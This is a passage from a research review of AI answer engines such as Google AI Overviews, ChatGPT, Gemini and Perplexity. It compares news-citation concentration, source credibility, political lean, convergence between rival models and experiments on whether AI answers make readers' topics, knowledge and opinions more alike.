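The number of people these differences affect depends on how often Google shows an AI answer, and Google can change that for a whole subject at once. In the data from Aral and colleagues, AI answered 1% of Covid queries in 2024 and 66% in 2025. Google was expanding AI Overviews on every topic at the time, but much more slowly. In the seven countries that already had the feature, the rate for other health queries rose by 42%, so Google seems to have lifted a restriction specific to Covid.

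Aral and colleagues attribute the change to President Trump, who ended federal efforts against Covid misinformation online on his first day back in office in January 2025. They write that AI answers on the subject increased "almost overnight", but they collected no data between November 2024 and late August 2025, so the increase could have come at any time in those nine months. Google might also have relaxed the restriction because the pandemic had faded and official advice no longer changed from week to week. The Covid category contained only 74 queries, which are enough to show a jump this large but can't establish its cause.

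Half of the AI answers about Covid showed no sources for readers to check, compared with 8% of answers on other subjects. An audit that counts citations leaves out answers without sources.

Google also limits AI Overviews for political searches, but how much depends heavily on the wording. AI Overviews appeared for only 7.5% of the trending political searches that Xu and colleagues ran, but appeared 93.8% of the time when Grossman and colleagues asked what each member of Congress, and each runner-up in the last election, was known for.

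### Concentration in news citations

News outlets received only 9% of the citations that Yang analyzed. The news citations from OpenAI's models were heavily concentrated, with 67.3% going to 20 outlets and 22.8% to Reuters alone. The top 20 outlets received much smaller shares of the news citations from Google's models (31.9%) and Perplexity's (28.5%).

The top three outlets accounted for 42% of OpenAI's news citations, 9% of Google's and 8% of Perplexity's, compared with 23% of the articles in the 2017 audit of Google's Top Stories box. These differences suggest that concentration depends on the company and is not an automatic result of writing an answer. They do not prove that Google's models draw on more diverse sources than its search engine, because the people in Yang's sample asked questions in many languages and from many countries, while the Top Stories study used a fixed list of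 queries.

In *Revealed* (2026), the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, found much higher concentration in Google's products. It put 100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google Search in October and November 2025 and analyzed more than 2,500 links. Google produced an AI Overview for 61 questions. The BBC appeared in 52.5% of those overviews and in none of the answers from ChatGPT or Gemini. The Guardian appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers, the Telegraph in 4% and the Daily Mail in none.

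Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, reports the leading outlet's share of each tool's news links. That share alone sets a minimum for the HHI and a maximum for the effective number of outlets:

| Tool | Leading outlet | Share of news links | HHI at least | Effective number at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | BBC | 41% | 1,681 | 5.9 |
| Gemini | The Guardian | 37% | 1,369 | 7.3 |
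| Perplexity | BBC | 31% | 961 | 10.4 |
| ChatGPT | The Guardian | 27% | 729 | 13.7 |

Nielsen calculated a fuller HHI for each tool from the shares of its ten most-cited outlets and compared the results with British data from 2017. The AI tools were far more concentrated than any way of reaching online news had been that year. The 2017 figures come from *Concentration of online news traffic and publishers' reliance on platform referrals* (Nielsen and Fletcher, 2022), which used software that recorded which sites people visited. Visits were highly concentrated when people went straight to a news site, and much less so when they arrived through search, social media or aggregators (Fletcher, 2022).

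Nielsen's warning that prompted answers and real visits are not directly comparable should be taken seriously. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote the 100 questions, and each counted equally, regardless of how many people would ask it. The 2017 data probably come from the panel in Reuters Institute's *Mapping Online News Discovery for Computer Users in the UK*, which followed more than 3,400 people for a month on desktops and laptops but not on phones. Search has also changed since then. IPPR could have avoided most of these problems by recording Google's ordinary results for the same 100 questions, but it tested only AI tools.

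Research in France by Nikos Smyrnaios and Olivier Koch offers some support for Nielsen's conclusion. They used a somewhat different method and, according to Nielsen, also found concentration of about 2,000, the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

### Clicks and publisher blocking

Data on clicks allow a fairer comparison with search. In *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026) used commercial estimates of the visits that 8,082 news and media sites received from search engines and from five chatbots. In 2025, visits from search had a concentration index (HHI) of 57, the same as if about 175 sites had received equal shares. For chatbots, the index ranged from 166 for Grok, equivalent to about 60 sites, to 475 for Perplexity, equivalent to about 21. Because the comparison uses the same outlets, year and data provider throughout, it is the best available evidence that chatbots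 direct news readers to fewer sites than search does.

This evidence has limits too. People may ask chatbots different questions from the ones they type into Google, and estimates based on few visits are less reliable. The chatbot figures also exclude AI Overviews, which far more people use.

Some of the concentration may come from publishers' own decisions. The BBC blocks AI companies' crawlers, which probably explains its absence from ChatGPT and Gemini, although it came first on Perplexity despite the block. It also came first in AI Overviews, which it had no separate way to opt out of in late 2025. The Guardian licenses its journalism to OpenAI, which may help it on ChatGPT but cannot explain its lead on Gemini.

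Zhou and colleagues followed sites before and after they blocked Perplexity, and estimated that blocking reduced a site's visits from Perplexity by 46–48%. Those visits went mainly to other sites of similar size. Because large publishers block most often, other large publishers gained most. But blocking explains only part of the rise in concentration. The HHI of visits from Perplexity rose from about 260 in the service's early months to about 590 at the end of 2025, while the sites still open to it became only slightly more concentrated. The rest of the increase must come from how Perplexity selects sources or from what its users ask and click.

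Blocking Gemini may also make a site less likely to appear in Google's AI Overviews. Grossman and colleagues found that 21 popular publishers, including The New York Times, CNN and Reuters, never appeared in Gemini's answers because they had blocked it from using their pages. AI Overviews could still cite these and other blocking sites, but included them less often than ordinary search did. The researchers could not explain why.

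### Why the audits disagree on credibility

Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews cite more low-credibility sites than ordinary results do, but Xu and colleagues found the reverse. In the Xu study, sites cited in AI Overviews had an average credibility score of 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the ordinary links on the same pages. On that scale, Reuters scores 1.000, The New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407.

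The comparison group explains much of this. Half the first-page links in Xu and colleagues' sample led to social and video platforms, which lowered the page's average. When the researchers compared AI Overviews only with the links near the top, the advantage disappeared:

| Links compared | AI Overviews | Results page |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
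| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The AI Overview scores vary slightly because each row covers a different set of queries. Readers look mostly at the top of the page, so the upper rows are more relevant to what they lose when an AI Overview replaces their usual reading. In those rows the results page scores higher than the AI Overview, as Aral and colleagues would expect, but only by a few hundredths of a point.

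Changing the rating organization did not reverse Xu and colleagues' result. They repeated their test with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, the American organization Aral and colleagues used, which rates news sites for accuracy and political bias. AI Overviews still scored higher than the whole page.

The advantage of AI Overviews depends on which sites have a rating. When Xu and colleagues included only sites that also appear on a second, narrower list, the advantage fell from 0.110 to 0.008 on their original scale, probably because the narrower list omits most social platforms. They found no significant difference using a third list, which rates sites by the links between them.

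Aral and colleagues had credibility ratings for only about a fifth of the sites in their data. They also merged medium and low credibility into a single "low" category, so a newspaper with a patchy record counts the same as a site that promotes conspiracy theories. Their queries were mostly general questions, while half of Xu and colleagues' queries were about sports, which many professional news outlets cover.

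Other studies suggest that the differences are small or depend on the service. For the questions about American politicians, Grossman and colleagues found that 11.4% of the rated sources in AI Overviews had medium or low credibility, compared with 10.6% in ordinary results and 15.0% in Gemini. Zhou and colleagues, who also used Media Bias/Fact Check, found that chatbots sent readers to more accurate sites than search did. On a scale from 0 (most accurate) to 10 (least accurate), visits from chatbots averaged between 1.68 and 2.18, and visits from search averaged 2.50. These findings don't support a general claim that AI answers rely on either worse or better sources than search.

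### Why the audits disagree on political lean

Yang reports a pronounced left-leaning bias in AI citations, whereas Aral and colleagues report that AI Overviews cite fewer left-leaning sites than search does, and more from the center and right. Both can be correct, because Yang compared left with right, while Aral and colleagues compared AI with search. For example, if 40% of the sites in search results leaned left and 10% leaned right, an AI engine whose citations were 30% left and 15% right would still lean left, but less than search does.

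Yang's review of earlier research supports this explanation. Yang notes that Google's ordinary results already lean left, and describes a test by Kokil Jaidka and Shaz Furniturewala with more than 80,000 queries in 11 countries. Their AI search tool, which combined GPT-4o with a news database, leaned slightly less left than Google News and cited more low-quality sources. Both results match those of Aral and colleagues.

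Studies also define "center" differently. Yang classifies outlets by whether Democrats or Republicans shared them on Twitter, and counts The New York Times, CNN and The Guardian as center. By that standard, between 73% and 85% of each company's news citations went to the center, 15–26% to the left and about 1% or less to the right. Media Bias/Fact Check, which Aral and colleagues used, judges an outlet's content and places The New York Times and The Guardian, two of the world's most-cited outlets, left of center.

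The click data suggest small political differences between most chatbots and search. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, visits from search averaged −0.43 on a scale from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). Visits from Perplexity, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT averaged between −0.41 and −0.48. Visits from Claude averaged −0.72, which is further left but still only 0.29 points from search.

### What readers see and what shaped the answer

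Citation counts include sources that most readers never see. Google displays only three sources beside an AI Overview until the reader asks for more, according to Grossman and colleagues. An overview with nine citations can therefore look the same to most readers as one with three.

Few readers open a source. Aral and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center analysis of American users, which found that people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared and 15% when none did. They clicked a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits. A small site could therefore appear more often in AI Overviews than it did in search results and still lose readers.

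Some cited sources also contribute nothing to an answer's main claim. Hours before the boxers Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua fought in December 2025, an AI Overview recorded by Grossman and colleagues stated that Paul had won. It cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, contained the claim.

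## Whether competing answer engines say different things

If ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overview use different evidence and stress different arguments when answering a question about rent control, competition gives the public some external pluralism, even if each answer is narrow. This makes the market-power view more attractive, because a remedy that creates new rivals would also create new answers. If the three answers are nearly the same, a reader gains little by switching, and weakening Google would leave the public with much the same account of rent control. Pluralism lawyers would then have a better case for regulating the answers themselves, though defenders of the technology could reply that the answers are similar because they are correct.

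### Rival engines cite different websites

Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, took 11,000 queries that people had typed into Google around 2018 and submitted them to ordinary Google search, AI Overviews and an OpenAI model with web search. They then repeated the test with Perplexity. For each service they listed the 100 most-cited websites and calculated the Jaccard overlap between the lists. The last column converts that score into the number of sites two lists have in common:

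| Services compared | Jaccard overlap | Sites on both lists |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews and Google results | 0.68 | 81 |
| Perplexity and Google results | 0.38 | 55 |
| Perplexity and AI Overviews | 0.35 | 52 |
| OpenAI model and Google results | 0.25 | 40 |
| OpenAI model and AI Overviews | 0.24 | 39 |

The services also favor different kinds of site. Encyclopedias and reference works made up 27.3% of the sites the OpenAI model cited, compared with about 10% for AI Overviews and 11% for Google's results. Social media and forums made up 0.1% for the OpenAI model, 8.5% for AI Overviews and 13.4% for Google's results. IPPR similarly found that each AI tool favors different news outlets.

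The OpenAI model was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, which the researchers used through OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI has since replaced its models several times, so the exact figures are a poor guide to ChatGPT today. In the Perplexity test, which used a newer model from xAI, the sources also differed clearly from Google's.

Rival engines may share more sources on obscure subjects. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) compared Google with four AI engines on consumer questions and found that the AI engines relied on a concentrated, shared set of sources for niche subjects. ChatGPT and Copilot also cited the same one-man website before the 2026 midterms.

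Some of the difference between engines is due to chance. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) reports that when ChatGPT was asked the same question twice in a day, the pages it cited overlapped by just 15%. Grossman and colleagues ran queries twice through Gemini and found an overlap of 0.46, compared with 0.78 for ordinary Google results. The lists in *Answer Bubbles* cover thousands of queries, so chance matters less there.

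Search also makes the answers less consistent. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), chatbots without search gave inconsistent answers to 14.7% of the questions in a social bias test, compared with 21.2% when they used search. Two people who ask the same engine the same question may therefore get different answers without knowing it.

### Similar answers from different sources

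Answer engines can cite different websites and still give similar answers. In June and July 2026, Li, Guan and colleagues sent 500 queries, translated into Chinese, to Google and to Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine (*Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, 2026). The two companies' overviews cited 3,183 websites altogether, but only 103 of these (3%) appeared in both companies' citations. Yet the answers had a median similarity of 0.81, on a scale where 1 means two texts have the same meaning.

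The overlap score makes the sources look more separate than they were. Baidu cited 443 sites and Google 2,843, so the score could not have exceeded 0.16 even if Google had cited every site Baidu did. Google's overviews cited 23% of the sites Baidu cited. The sites Baidu cited most were mainly its own, including its encyclopedia and question-and-answer site.

Most of the queries asked for general facts, such as where the Amur leopard lives, and reliable sources in any country should agree on those. Politics was not one of the six topics, so the audit cannot show what happens when Chinese and Western sources conflict. Li and colleagues also warn against linking the two results query by query, because they measured source overlap across the whole collection but answer similarity for each query. The most similar answers might have come from the few queries on which the companies shared sources.

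*Ask Again* (2026) compared the ranked lists that ChatGPT produces when someone repeats a question. Two lists based on the same search terms had an average similarity of 0.82 if they cited the same websites and 0.77 if they cited different ones, so changing the websites made little difference to the answer. Grossman and colleagues found a clearer connection for Gemini, with a correlation of 0.55 between how much its sources changed between runs and how much its text changed. Part of that correlation may reflect easy factual questions, for which both the sources and the text tend to stay the same.

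Engines with different citation lists may also draw heavily on the same source for their text. For a sample of queries, Huang and colleagues split each answer into individual facts and estimated how strongly each cited page supported them. Wikipedia scored above the average for sources cited in the same answer, by 2.6 percentage points for the OpenAI model, 5.4 for AI Overviews and 9.6 for Perplexity. Social media and forums scored 22.1 points below average in AI Overviews, so a link to a tenants' discussion on Reddit may make the citations more varied without contributing much to the text.

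However, Huang and colleagues scored each page by its best-matching passage, which gives long pages more chances to match. When they averaged over all of a page's passages instead, the disadvantage of short pages almost disappeared. Wikipedia articles are often long, so Wikipedia's advantage may also be partly an effect of the scoring method.

The tone of the answers also converges. Words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of the OpenAI model's text without search and 1.5% with it. Words that express certainty also became rarer, but less so. AI Overviews hedged less, at 1.0%, although that may only reflect how Google's model writes. On education, history and business, the OpenAI model with search and AI Overviews hedged almost equally. A reader who consults both to see whether economists are sure about rent control may find equally confident wording.

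The best evidence about the content of live engines comes from the concept counts of Kirsten and colleagues, in which every AI tool covered at least 71% of the concepts on average. Two tools that each cover 71% must share at least 42% of all the concepts (71 + 71 − 100), and they probably share more. However, Huang and colleagues cite an audit by Desheng Hu and others in which answers from two Google features, AI Overviews and the older boxes that quote a single page, disagreed on 33% of queries about baby care and pregnancy. A second engine therefore reliably gives a reader different links, but how much new content it adds depends on the question.

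### How alike the underlying models are

Part of every answer comes from the language model rather than the pages it retrieves. *What and Whose Knowledge?*, the comparison of 27 models by Dustin Wright, Isabelle Augenstein and colleagues, measured the variety of claims within each model. This doesn't measure how much models agree with each other, since two models could each make 2,000 distinct claims about rent control and share all of them or none.

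The comparison is still useful because it tested the models with and without retrieval. Retrieval raised the diversity score by about 657 from a baseline of about 940. Even the most varied model, GPT-5, scored about 16% below a collection of web pages from Google. Larger models scored lower than smaller ones. Retrieval increased diversity more for topics about the United States than for topics about most other countries, probably because the searches ran in the US region. For five of eight countries, the models' claims reflected English-language Wikipedia significantly more than the local edition, and the reverse was not true for any country. If rival models all rely on English sources, a reader interested in Brazilian history cannot correct for that by switching between them.

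In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description, to more than 70 models without web search. Average similarity between the responses of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.81 and sometimes used the same phrases.

Those scores are less striking than they look. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed responses from 43 of the models and found that two responses to the same request scored about 0.7 even when they expressed different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. Jiang and colleagues had used responses to unrelated requests as their baseline, and those scored only about 0.1.

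Some convergence remained. Pairs of responses in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, though those pairs came from the same model rather than from rivals. Of the responses about time, 90% contained the river metaphor. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team had human responses for comparison. The similarity scores for Baidu and Google need the same caution.

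### Topics that models leave out

Rival models could also resemble each other in what they omit. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) studied the effect of post-training, in which a company teaches a model already trained on huge amounts of text to follow instructions and avoid harmful replies. They asked models from eight open families for the best solution to climate change, before and after post-training, using 64 wordings of the question 50 times each.

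Post-training made the models much more likely to mention renewable energy and less likely to mention political change or alternative economic systems. In a second test, on homelessness and poverty, the models became more likely to suggest a universal basic income and less likely to suggest reforms to how landlords operate. The odds of mentioning landlord reform fell by about 95%, a drop that would take a topic from 20% of answers to about 1%.

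The prompts probably exaggerate the loss, because many asked for the "best" or "most promising" solution in one sentence, which leaves little room for a second idea. The models also had no web access. Peter and colleagues accept that retrieved pages might bring missing topics back, but argue that a model can still tend to leave them out even when those pages contain them.

The direction of the change varies between models. Post-training made the open models less likely to mention nuclear power, but recent commercial models from four companies mentioned it much more often. A model built for climate questions covered a range of topics closer to that of the models before post-training. A specialist rival might therefore add more variety than another general chatbot, which matters if competition policy is meant to produce diversity.

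### Why rival models converge

Companies train their models on large parts of the same public web, so the models learn many of the same facts, framings and mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gave 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and found that their errors had correlations of between 0.74 and 0.82. A standard formula converts a correlation (r) among N forecasters into the number of independent forecasters who would be equally useful:

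Effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

Three models with a correlation of 0.78 are equivalent to 3 ÷ 2.56, or about 1.2, independent forecasters. By this measure, asking all three companies' models is only slightly better than asking one. Ten copies of a single model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, according to *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026).

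These figures overstate how much the models copy one another's reasoning. Forecasters who all give an unpredictable event a 50% chance will all miss by the same amount, even if they share no sources. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) describes a related problem with questions of unequal difficulty. Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent and every question were equally hard, both would be right or both wrong 58% of the time. But if each gets 95% of the easy half right and 45% of the hard half, that figure rises to about 70%, even if their mistakes within each half are independent.

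Similar tuning is a second cause. Most companies ask people to rate a model's answers and then train the model to produce more of what the raters liked. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture* attributes much of the similarity to this practice. Peter and colleagues' climate results fit that explanation, since they show common shifts across eight model families from different developers.

Engines can also search the same index, the stored copy of the web from which they retrieve pages. ChatGPT has used results from Bing, and Gemini uses Google Search. Engines that share an index can still use different pages. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results for ChatGPT's own search terms, as were 93% of the pages Gemini cited. About half of ChatGPT's pages, though, came from websites that appeared in Google's top 50. The US remedy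 that makes Google share search data with competitors could therefore add engines but still lead them to many of the same websites.

Licensing deals can make answer engines' sources more alike when a publisher licenses its content to every company, or less alike when it licenses to only one. The Associated Press has licensed its news to both OpenAI and Google, and *Time* has agreements with both OpenAI and Perplexity. None of the studies above separates the effect of these deals from that of publishers' decisions to block crawlers.

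### When a better shared tool leads to worse choices

Similar answers may do harm even if they are also the most accurate ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that sharing a more accurate tool can make a group worse off. In their model, two firms, in random order, each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking, then hires the highest-ranked person still available.

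Suppose there are three candidates: Maria, who is excellent, and two others who are equally mediocre. Each firm's own evaluator ranks Maria first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%.

If both firms use their own evaluators, the first misses Maria 40% of the time. The second then chooses between Maria and one other candidate, and chooses wrongly 30% of the time, so both miss her in 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of cases. If both use the algorithm, they hire the top two names on a single list, so they miss Maria whenever she is last, which is 15% of the time.

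The firms will adopt the algorithm anyway, as each firm's chance of hiring Maria shows:

| The firm uses | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 44% | 40.5% |
| The algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the rival does, yet both firms end up with a 42.5% chance instead of 44%.

The loss is usually small, and it disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples it was about 4%, and in another, with three firms, each firm's average result fell only from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm does no harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the greatest possible loss in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk.

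Independent mistakes are an advantage in search too, although the competition between the firms does not carry over. Only one firm can hire Maria, but a million people can read the same study of rent control. If everyone uses an engine that overlooks an important study 15% of the time, everyone misses it together. If two neighbors use different engines that each overlook it 20% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, both miss it only 4% of the time. When only one of them finds the study, that neighbor can tell the other.

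This advantage depends on people discussing what they read and on engines making different mistakes, which the forecasting results put in some doubt. But the model assumes that everyone who uses the algorithm gets the same ranking. Live engines change their sources from one run to the next, so even people who use the same engine will not always miss the same study.

### One model or many over ten rounds of training

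Models could also become more similar over time if companies train new ones on text that earlier ones wrote. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether a larger number of different models would protect against the resulting loss of knowledge. They divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model and trained each copy on its own part. The copies then wrote new text, which the researchers mixed together, divided equally again and used to train the next round. After each of ten rounds, they measured how well the models predicted unseen Wikipedia text.

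The single model did best at first, because it had the whole collection to learn from, but deteriorated quickly. The group of 16 models started badly and improved. Averaged over all ten rounds, the group of four did best. With a larger model, the best group size rose to 16. Replacing 10% of the machine-written text with original Wikipedia text in each round narrowed the gap between the groups, but variety still helped in the long run.

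Hodel and West created variety by giving each copy of the model different text to train on. The large AI companies all train on much of the same web, so another general-purpose chatbot would not add this kind of variety. The experiment also used models that are tiny by current standards and trained them almost entirely on their own output, whereas companies continue to add human writing to their training data.

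Live search gives further protection, because an engine can retrieve a new study of rent control that its model has never seen. Wright and colleagues warn that the extra diversity from retrieval could disappear if machine-written pages crowd out human ones. Hodel and West's results are a reason to want differently trained models in the long run. But they are only weak evidence about whether ChatGPT and Gemini now give readers different arguments, because the study measured how well models predict encyclopedia text.

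## Whether AI answers make people's knowledge and opinions more alike

AI answers could make readers more alike by giving them the same topics to think about, teaching them the same facts, or moving them toward the same opinions. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, everyone in a city may have heard about a vote on rent control and know what the proposal says, yet still disagree about it. In the largest experiment so far, AI answers gave newspaper readers more topics in common. In other experiments, people learned about as much from chatbots as from search engines. AI can also move the average opinion, but the best test of whether opinions become more alike found no sign that they do.

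### What people do when an answer appears

The click rates mentioned earlier, 8% on pages with an AI Overview and 15% on pages without one, come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which analyzed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People also stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

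Google decides which searches get an overview, so the gap between 8% and 15% does not measure the overview's effect. Google shows overviews mostly for questions, and someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound has less reason to open a website than someone who types the name of a shop. Pages with an overview would probably get fewer clicks even if Google hid the overview. The researchers also could not see the original pages, so they reran the March searches in April and recorded whether an overview appeared then. They must have misclassified some visits as a result.

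In a later paper, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) accounted for each query's length and wording and each person's habits. The gap remained, although it was smaller for longer queries. They still say that their data cannot establish cause.

In January and February 2026, Agarwal and Sen ran an experiment, reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026). They recruited 1,065 Americans to install a browser extension and randomly assigned them to groups. One group saw Google as usual. For another, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the links up to fill the space. More than 95% of these two groups noticed no change or were unsure whether anything had changed.

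When Google produced an overview, people who saw it clicked through to an average of 0.38 websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people for whom it was hidden. The first group clicked on nothing in 72% of these searches and the second in 54%, the figures The Argument cited. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the difference can be attributed to the overview. When Google produced no overview, the two groups behaved alike. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality*, the researchers later swapped the groups, and the difference in clicks reversed. The lost clicks came mainly from searches for information rather than searches for a particular site or something to buy.

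AI Overviews therefore cause people to open fewer pages, but their effect on what people know is less clear. People without overviews were as satisfied with their searches as people with them, and Agarwal and Sen did not test anyone's knowledge or opinions. A reader who skips one page about rent control may have missed the tenants' best argument, or only a repetition of the overview. Chatbots may also lead people to explore more widely. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026), a study of people's everyday browsing, linked the use of language models with more exploration by individuals and a shift in which parts of the web got attention.

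### More topics in common at The Washington Post

The Washington Post tested AI answers on its website between October 1 and November 7, 2024, before releasing the feature to the public. Software assigned each reader to one of two groups when they first used the site's search box. The first group got the usual list of Post articles. The second got the same kind of list below an AI answer that cited up to five articles. Lee and colleagues analyzed the records of 37,561 readers, 10,922 of whom were in the second group.

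The researchers used software to sort the newspaper's archive into 58 topics. An article could belong to several, so one that was 60% about housing and 40% about elections added 0.6 to the first topic and 0.4 to the second. They used the label "shared" for the 14 topics that the most readers in the first group had read about. They counted each AI answer as one item, like an article, and gave it the average topic mix of the articles it cited.

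| Measure | List only | List and AI answers | List and AI answers, counting only opened articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items per reader on the 14 shared topics | 0.676 | 1.144 | 0.685 |
| Items per reader on the other 44 topics | 0.687 | 1.339 | 0.757 |
| Shared topics as a percentage of all items | 50% | 46% | 47% |
| Effective number of topics per reader | 4.58 | 5.55 | 4.61 |

The first two columns show how attention can spread out while readers gain more in common. Readers who got AI answers took in 82% more items overall, with increases of 69% on shared topics and 95% on other topics. They therefore had more shared material in absolute terms, but it made up a smaller part of what they saw.

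Suppose one reader opens an article about the election and another opens one about baseball. If both then see an AI answer about the election and rents, the first reader has read about two topics and the second about three, and they share two. Both have read more widely than before, and they now have something to discuss. This can easily happen when the answer adds to what people already read. If readers had time for only a fixed number of items, each shared item would have to replace another.

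The average overlap between readers also rose, mostly because more readers took in something the researchers could measure. The average similarity between two readers' topics went from 0.026 to 0.068, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers scored a pair as zero if either reader had taken in nothing measurable. The share of readers with something measurable rose from 60% to 89%, so the share of pairs in which both had something rose from about 36% to 80%. Dividing the averages by those shares gives the similarity among such pairs alone, which rose only from about 0.070 to 0.086.

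Nearly all of these gains depend on counting an answer as read once it appeared on the screen. AI answers supplied 98% of the increase on shared topics. If only opened articles count, the share of readers who saw anything mainly about a shared topic fell slightly, from 36.9% to 35.1%, and the number of topics per reader barely changed.

Counting each answer as equal to an article is also generous, because the answers were only about a tenth as long. By that count the AI group received 82% more material, but it received only 14% more words. When the researchers gave each answer half the weight of an article, the gain on shared topics fell from 69% to about 35%.

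Some indirect evidence suggests that people did read the answers. They spent about 13 seconds longer on the results page per search, and the average search produced 56 words of AI text, which take about 14 seconds to read at a typical speed of 240 words a minute. Some of the extra time must have gone to looking at the cited articles, but it seems unlikely that most people ignored the text. The experiment suggests that AI answers briefly exposed readers to more topics, some of them shared, without changing how varied the articles opened by the typical reader were.

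Every source in the experiment came from one newsroom, with the same editors and standards. On the open web, an answer engine such as Google's also chooses among outlets, so its answers could cover many topics while relying on a few newspapers. Lee and colleagues did not measure viewpoints, so an answer that gave only the landlords' side would have been classed under housing, just like one that gave both sides.

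The Post's readers also behaved differently from Google's users. They opened a cited article after 14% of searches, and the AI answer did not make them more likely to leave. They searched 29% more often and opened slightly more articles in total. They had presumably come to the Post's website to read articles, while many people go to Google for a single fact.

The experiment also took place around a presidential election, but this probably does not explain the result. Many people follow the same story during an election, yet shared consumption still rose when the researchers excluded political topics. A more basic limitation is that the Post ran the test itself and did not disclose exactly how it assigned readers to groups. The groups differed slightly from the start, although adjusting for the measured differences changed the estimates little.

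### Facts learned from chatbots and from search

Two people can read about the same topic and learn different facts. Experiments on learning mostly test whether people become better informed, which is related to whether their knowledge becomes more alike. For example, if people start with different guesses about how rent control affects housing supply and all learn the same correct figure, their knowledge has converged. Search engines can also produce this convergence, so it is important to compare the effect of AI answers with that of search.

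*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with 1,147 people. Participants researched two of four political subjects (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid policy), some with a chatbot and others with an ordinary search engine. Before and after, they rated how far they agreed with a series of true and false statements. Research increased belief in the true statements and reduced belief in the false ones, and the changes were almost the same size in both groups. Chatbot users finished slightly sooner, in an average of 17.9 minutes compared with 19.8 for search engine users.

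Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, reached a similar result in two American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, but about as much as people who used Google. The one difference in ChatGPT's favor was that people who engaged with it directly understood the material better.

Tests like these can miss a change in the variety of what people know, because they check knowledge of a fixed list of statements. A reader who knows only those statements scores as well as one who also knows ten unusual things about the subject. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) came closer to measuring this variety, in seven experiments with 10,462 participants. People who learned from an AI summary developed shallower knowledge than people who followed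 links, even when both sets of results contained the same core facts. The advice that the AI-summary group then wrote for others was also sparser and less original.

Melumad and Yun's explanation is that people who follow links have to find and combine the sources themselves. Ten people researching rent control this way will combine them slightly differently, and some will notice details that others miss, while ten people who read a finished summary all get the same arrangement. Their work is the strongest experimental evidence that AI answers make people's knowledge more alike, although it concerns the details and connections people add rather than the main facts.

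Shared knowledge can also be wrong. Aral and colleagues describe two randomized experiments in which AI search tools halved the time people needed. The users were about as accurate as people with traditional search when the AI was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. In their own experiment, Aral and colleagues found that adding links and citations made people trust AI answers more, even if the links were incorrect or invented. Readers given a list of links would probably have made different mistakes from one another.

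### Whether opinions converge

The average opinion can change without people becoming more alike. If an AI answer moves every voter one point toward rent control on a ten-point scale, support rises, but landlords and tenants are as far apart as before. Opinions converge only if the spread gets smaller. Most persuasion experiments report the average but not the spread, so they are weaker evidence about homogenization than they first appear.

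Early research suggested that AI search could make people's opinions more divided. In 2024 Nikhil Sharma, Vera Liao and Ziang Xiao compared traditional web search with a conversational search tool they had built. Participants researched controversial subjects, such as whether the federal government should fund "sanctuary cities", which limit their cooperation with immigration authorities. According to the summary in *ConSearcher* (2026), conversational search increased both polarization and selective exposure, the tendency to seek out information that supports what one already thinks. A chatbot biased toward the user's opinion could strengthen these effects.

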